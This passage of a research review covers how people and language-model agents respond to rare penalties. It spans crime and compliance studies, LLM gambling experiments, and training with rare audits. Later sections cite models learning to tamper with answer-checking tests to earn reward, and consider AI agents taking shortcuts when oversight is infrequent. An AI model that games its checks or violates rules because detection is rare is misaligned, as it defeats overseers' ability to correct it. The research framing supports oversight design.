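where *p* is the true detection probability and σ² measures how uncertain people are about it. If *p* is 0.1 and σ² is 0.0082, a catch raises the estimate to about 18%, while an undetected crime lowers it only to about 9%. But undetected crimes are nine times as common as catches, so the average estimate remains at 10%.

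Punishing someone therefore makes that person less likely to offend than someone who escaped, but it need not reduce the overall crime rate. Miceli and colleagues worked through several cases, on the assumption that the possible gains from crime are evenly spread:

- If a person's gain is the same in both periods, crime falls. Those who escaped were already offending and can't offend any more than they did, while some of those who got caught stop.
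- If the gain changes between periods, the two effects cancel out and the crime rate stays the same. The same is true if the second offender is a different person who saw everything that happened to the first.
- If the second person sees only punishments, and not undetected crimes, crime falls. Seeing no punishment could mean that nobody committed a crime, so it lowers the perceived risk by less.

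In the last case, the authorities would do better to publicise arrests and say little about unsolved crimes. But Miceli and colleagues find no strong case for catching more offenders, or for punishing them more heavily, just because people learn from experience. They also assume that the severity of the sanction does not affect how people update their beliefs about the probability of being caught. *Does the Severity of Sanctions Influence Learning about Enforcement Policy?* tested that assumption in an experiment and found that severity does affect learning, so people may form different beliefs about the risk under two policies with the same expected penalty.

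### How the predictions differ

Rational learning and reliance on small samples both predict that people will take more risks after a run of unpunished violations, but the predictions differ after long experience. Rational learners become more certain as they see more outcomes, so each new catch changes their estimate less and the estimate ends up close to the true rate, whereas people who consult only a few memories keep neglecting a rare penalty.

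Some field evidence supports rational learning. Miceli and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maniloff of oil and gas producers, in which regulatory actions against other firms had less effect on a firm the more such actions it had already seen. They cite a similar finding for juvenile offenders, whose estimates of the risk changed less after an arrest as they gained experience. But the random-sampling models also predict a weak response to any single catch, so a better test would be whether experienced firms break the rules at the rate that the true risk justifies.

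The two accounts also differ in what happens when people already know the odds. Someone who fully believes a stated probability has nothing left to learn about it from a fine. Miceli and colleagues mention evidence that fines matter anyway. In one study, customers of a video rental business returned videos late less often after paying a late fee, although the fees had not changed. Experiments on tax compliance also suggest that experience can affect people who know the probabilities. But the rental customers may have forgotten the fee or never noticed it, and a late fee is not a rare punishment, so the study is better evidence that experience matters in general than that people underweight rare risks.

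In Teodorescu and colleagues' experiment, frequent detection still had an advantage when the fine was announced, so, unlike in Ben-Shahar's case, it must have done more than teach people the size of the penalty.

Workplace safety matches the experiments more closely. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) cites research showing that unsupervised workers often fail to use protective gear, even if they overestimate the risk. This parallels the experimental finding that people can overestimate a risk and still underweight it in their choices. This evidence includes three of the four measurements, but not each worker's record of past outcomes. Workers may also find the gear so uncomfortable that going without it is worth the risk.

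Another of their examples comes from Israel in the late 1990s, when most buyers of new cars chose a more expensive radio with a detachable front panel to deter thieves. Within two weeks, most had stopped removing the panel. Most had presumably seen no theft in that time, so the change is much as the laboratory results would suggest. They had also learned how tedious it was to remove the panel every time they parked, which they might not have foreseen when they bought the radio.

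### An app that usually saves time

Plonsky and colleagues applied the idea to the COVID-19 pandemic, in which careless behavior usually saved a little effort and rarely led to an infection. They tried to make a safer choice more rewarding on most occasions, rather than make carelessness less rewarding. They took the basic version of Roth and colleagues' game, which had a reckless and a responsible option, and added a third that represented using a health app.

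| Option | Usual payoff | Rare losses | Choices without the app | Choices with the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 1 | 60, with a 2% chance | 91% | 16% |
| Responsible | 0 | 60, with a 2% chance, if someone else is reckless | 9% | 22% |
| App | 2 | 19, with a 10% chance; also 60, with a 2% chance, if someone else is reckless | – | 62% |

The loss of 19 represents an app warning that sends the user into quarantine. This loss makes using the app slightly worse on average than behaving responsibly, whatever the other players do, and also riskier. A risk-averse person who knows the odds should never choose it. Prospect theory also predicts that people will avoid the app, because they should overweight the 10% chance of the loss. Yet the app was the most popular option, and the median rate of losing 60 across groups fell from 1.48% to 0.83%.

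The app was also a poor choice for each individual. If the other three players chose independently at the rates in the table, there was about a 41% chance that at least one was reckless. At that rate, a player using the app would have lost about 0.6 points a round on average, compared with 0.22 for a reckless player. The players seem to have cared more about which option usually did best than which did best on average, though Plonsky and colleagues concede that the players may have picked the option with the highest possible gain.

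A second experiment gave people more time to choose and had three buttons in both versions, in case the extra button alone had drawn choices away from the reckless option. The share of reckless choices still fell from 74% to 14%. Participants in both experiments could read all the payoffs, so this is evidence about people who have both a description and experience. It also comes from only one set of payoffs. Plonsky, Ayoub and Roth (2025), in *Underweighting of rare events in strategic games*, note that experiments on strategic interaction often leave out chance outcomes.

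Plonsky and colleagues also tried the idea in a nursing home in Israel in late 2020. The managers wanted employees to use a contact-tracing app at work, but repeated appeals had little effect. Employees had to queue at the start of each shift for a temperature check and questions about symptoms. On the researchers' advice, the managers let those who used the app join a much shorter queue, which saved them a few minutes a day.

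In the five weeks before the change, an average of 29.5 employees, about 19% of the staff, used the app each day. In the four weeks after it, the average was 113.8, about 74%, and usage stayed fairly stable. Usage had also jumped on two days before the change, for unknown reasons, which suggests that many employees had already installed the app. The shorter queue seems to have affected employees' daily use of the app more than their decision to install it.

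The study covered a single nursing home and had no comparison group, so something else could have changed at the same time, but the size and timing of the increase make the queue the most likely cause. The result does not show that employees had underweighted the risk of infection, because a worker who weighed every risk accurately would also like to save a few minutes a day. To test for underweighting, researchers would have to check whether employees keep using an app that saves time on most days but occasionally loses them more time than it saves.

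## 2025 to 2026: language-model agents that learn from their own outcomes

A language-model agent is a program in which a neural network trained to predict text chooses actions and receives the results as text. Researchers can put the agent's entire record in its prompt, whereas they rarely know everything that has happened to a real violator. If the agent neglects a rare loss included in that record, missing information cannot be the reason.

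An agent can learn from a penalty in two ways. The penalty can appear in the context window, the text the model can use when it produces its next output. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the effect ends when that text is gone. Developers can also use the penalty in training, which changes the weights and so affects every later session. Nearly all the evidence on rare losses concerns learning from the context window.

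### The same gamble, taken for a different reason

Horowitz and Plonsky gave the running example to people and to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each agent made 100 choices with full feedback. In a second task, the gamble usually lost 1 and occasionally gained 10, which made it slightly better on average than the sure 0.

In one version, the agent continued a chat that contained the earlier rounds. In the other, every prompt also listed all past choices and outcomes. The researchers ran 40 agents for each combination of model, version and task.

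| | Took the gamble with a rare loss | Chose what had paid more on the last round (same task) | Took the gamble with a rare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 98% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 91% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 81% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 94% | 14% |
| People | 71% | 67% | 28% |

The models took the losing gamble even more often than people did, but for a different reason. They mostly chose the safe option right after a loss of 10, but that reaction had almost disappeared one round later. They also did not show the wavy recency effect found in people.

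The agents with a full list could have worked out which option had done better overall. They would still have gambled sometimes, because even after 100 rounds the gamble has the better average 45% of the time. But they gambled in 74% and 90% of their choices, so records that happened to favor the gamble are not enough to explain the result.

Horowitz and Plonsky suggest, but did not test, that a model trained to predict the next word may treat the latest text as the most relevant. They made the models answer with a single character, so the models could not write out a calculation. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers picked them partly because they were cheap to run, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

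### What one detection would do

An agent that bases each choice on the last outcome violates on every round except the one after a detection, whatever the size of the fine. The next table compares it with the earlier model of a person who recalls five random violations. The expected value of violating is −0.1 in every row.

| Detection probability | Loss when caught | Violations, five memories | Violations, last outcome only |
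|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 109 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 41% | 10% |

Rare detection deters neither of them, but very frequent detection deters the agent that follows the last outcome much more. So even if people and agents commit violations at similar rates when detection is rare, they may respond differently to more inspections.

This prediction assumes full feedback. With partial feedback, the hot-stove effect could keep an agent complying indefinitely after one catch. In the chat version of the second task, however, GPT-4o mini repeated an option if it had just produced a gain and switched otherwise in 92% of its choices. An agent with that habit would instead comply once after a catch, gain nothing from complying, and return to violating without learning anything new about inspections.

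### Models that reason before they choose

Later experiments used other tasks, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with a fixation on the last outcome. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 120 people on a version of the Iowa Gambling Task. Players drew cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks paid more per card but carried penalties that made them worse in the long run. Each prompt listed the model's past choices and outcomes, and the model had to write down its reasons before choosing.

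In the last ten rounds, people drew from the two better decks 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models more than 95%. An agent that looked only at the last outcome would have kept returning to the bad decks. However, the instructions warned everyone that some decks were worse and should be avoided, a hint that Horowitz and Plonsky's agents did not get.

The two better decks are also a small test of matched policies, because they had the same long-run return but one had frequent small penalties and the other had rarer, larger ones.

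| Last ten rounds | Frequent small penalties | Rarer, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% |
| People | 32% | 29% |

The three models that favored the rarer penalties behaved as one would expect from underweighting. The other two, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Five models are too few to show that this training caused the difference.

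Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning models with ordinary conversational ones more systematically. They tested 20 models, six of them intermediate versions saved during training, and 360 people in the United States. Everyone faced the same three pairs of options, once as gains and once as losses:

| First option | Second option | Expected amounts |
|---|---|---|
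| 100 at 0.33 | 96 at 0.34 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 5,000 at 0.8 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 7 at 0.1 | 4 at 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The researchers call the difference in the models' choices between the two cases the description-history gap, because the models read the histories rather than generating them through their own choices.

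They measured how closely each model's choices tracked those of a risk-neutral agent. Across both formats, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading companies' reasoning models and below 0.5 for their conversational models. When histories replaced the odds, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more, and the conversational models moved much further from the risk-neutral choices. Smaller open-weight reasoning models also changed a great deal.

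The gap was not due to underweighting, however. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which a parameter above 1 means that a model underweights small probabilities. With histories, the parameter was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the three leading reasoning models and between 0.72 and 0.98 for the four conversational ones. The reasoning models weighted probabilities almost accurately, and most of the conversational models overweighted small ones. The theory described the conversational models' choices poorly, partly because those choices became much more erratic, and the researchers advise caution about the estimates.

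Their problems were also a weak test of rare detection. Only the last pair includes an outcome as rare as 10%, and it sets that outcome against another uncommon one, much like the exception in the 2004 experiment. If each option's 20 payoffs are independent draws, the worse option in that pair has the higher average about 41% of the time, so a model that read the history perfectly could still pick it. Both kinds of model read the same histories, though, so sampling error does not explain why they differed.

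*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that models make more rational choices when they generate reasoning before they answer, across several model families and sizes. Horowitz and Plonsky's result may therefore not apply to agents that reason, but none of these studies tested a reasoning model on the same 100 rounds.

### Notes, logs and copied mistakes

How an agent reacts to one bad outcome also depends on the other text in its context. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in October 2026 with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model chose between two tools for a routine task. The better tool failed 7% to 20% of the time, so a failure was a rare event by the 2004 definition. The prompt gave the success counts from at least 180 earlier runs of each tool and the result of the latest run.

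When the better tool failed by chance, the models switched to the worse one in only 0.4% of cases. An agent that chose based only on the last outcome would have switched every time. The success counts probably helped the models stay with the better tool, since counts are closer to stated odds than to a list of separate experiences.

Many agents also save written lessons after each run and read them before the next, so an outcome can affect later sessions without changing the model's weights. When the prompt included a lesson that the same model had written about the failure, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average, up from 0.4%. Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another.

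Lessons from a lucky success of the *worse* tool made almost no difference. If detection worked the same way, a note about one catch could deter an agent for longer than the catch alone, while a note about one unpunished violation would change little. But Nakayashiki gave each model only one lesson. When detection is rare, an agent would collect many notes about unpunished violations and few about catches, and the experiment did not test their combined effect.

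Small models can react in the opposite direction. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), all six models tested became more likely to repeat a failed command after the command and its error message appeared in their context. They reproduced it exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the text, regardless of what the error message contained. A model could similarly copy a violation from a record of its being punished, although a failed command is not a punishment.

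Early outcomes can matter more than late ones. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek, choosing repeatedly between two options with equal chances of a reward, tended to stick with the one that had rewarded them early. An agent like this could keep breaking a rule after being caught if its first few violations had been rewarded. The experiment had no rare losses, but its results suggest that the last-outcome rule may not hold for language models in general.

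### When the penalty changes the weights

Training can draw on many sessions at once. In the earlier example of 1,000 violators, two thirds were never caught, but the group as a whole was caught 400 times. If the violators were copies of one model, all 400 catches could affect the same weights. The sampling error that misleads a single agent should therefore matter less in training.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's model to this process. In their account, a penalty works by making an output less probable, and the model does not need to reason about the risk. Let *p* be the probability of an audit, *D* the difference in reward between good behavior and behavior caught by an audit, and Ω the extra reward for misbehaving. Training favors good behavior when

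*p* × *D* > Ω.

Only the product of *p* and *D* matters, as it does for Becker's risk-neutral offender.

Agarwal and colleagues also train the auditor, and each audit lowers its reward. In equilibrium, the audit probability is Ω/*D*, so making *D* ten times as large cuts audits to a tenth and leaves the rate of good behavior unchanged. Heavier penalties would then make detection rarer without anyone choosing that policy. But training does not reliably settle at this equilibrium, so the researchers keep adjusting the rewards. Their method cut false answers from a small coding model by up to 52%. They did not compare frequent small penalties with rare large ones.

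The product rule describes the average effect of training, but each update uses a limited number of attempts. In one common method, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the group's average reward. If every attempt gets the same reward, the group doesn't change the model. When all 16 attempts in a group are violations and each has a 0.01 probability of being detected, 85% of such groups include no detected violation and so have no effect.

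Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested a related problem with small models trained from scratch on puzzle games. The models had to learn to switch tools after the usual one had failed repeatedly. When they rarely tried switching, a training run usually learned to switch for all nine puzzle rules or for none. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch if about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful switch, and a 90% chance if about 80 were. These thresholds are for rare successes and may not apply to rare penalties, because a model that often commits a violation gives the algorithm many chances to punish it.

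Some versions of the method also divide each score by the spread of rewards within the group, which can shrink a heavy penalty. Suppose a group contains eight attempts at the running example, four that violate and four that comply. In 66% of such groups nobody is caught, and the scores of the violating attempts add up to +4. If one is caught, they add up to only −1, because the loss of 10 also widens the spread. Averaged over all outcomes, the total is about +2.2, so training would encourage violating although its expected value is negative. Without the division, the average is −0.2, so training would correctly favor complying. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues left the division out.

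*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) derives a similar error for a training method that does divide by the spread. If a model tries a bad action once and it succeeds by luck, the method can give that action too much credit. The derivation considers only such cases, so it does not show how large the error is on average. Like the eight-attempt example, it identifies a way training could neglect a rare penalty but does not show that this happens.

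In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), language models could earn full reward by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the test that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly on this reward. But when the researchers first trained models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, one model that had not learned to cheat before ended up cheating in 96% of its answers. The probability of detection was zero, so the experiment cannot show how training responds to a penalty that follows one violation in a hundred.

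### From gambles to oversight

It is an extrapolation to apply the gap to an AI agent that estimates how often someone checks its work, because Horowitz and Plonsky's agents had no rule to break and no overseer. They were told to choose and received a payoff in points, whereas a deployed model's training may lead it to follow a rule whatever the payoff.

The agents also got much clearer feedback than an agent at work normally would, because they saw the result of both options after every round. An agent that takes a shortcut and gets no response cannot tell whether nobody checked, whether someone checked and missed the shortcut, or whether a penalty will come later in training. It may also have no record of its earlier sessions. Its training data or instructions could also have described monitoring, in which case its choice would rest partly on description rather than experience.

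A direct test would give agents a task with a rule they could break and compare matched policies. Some agents would be told the detection rate, and others would have to learn it from their own records. Researchers would also need to ask each agent to estimate the rate, to separate underestimation from underweighting. A separate experiment would need to apply the same penalties in training, because an agent that ignores a rare penalty in its context might still learn from it if it changes the agent's weights.
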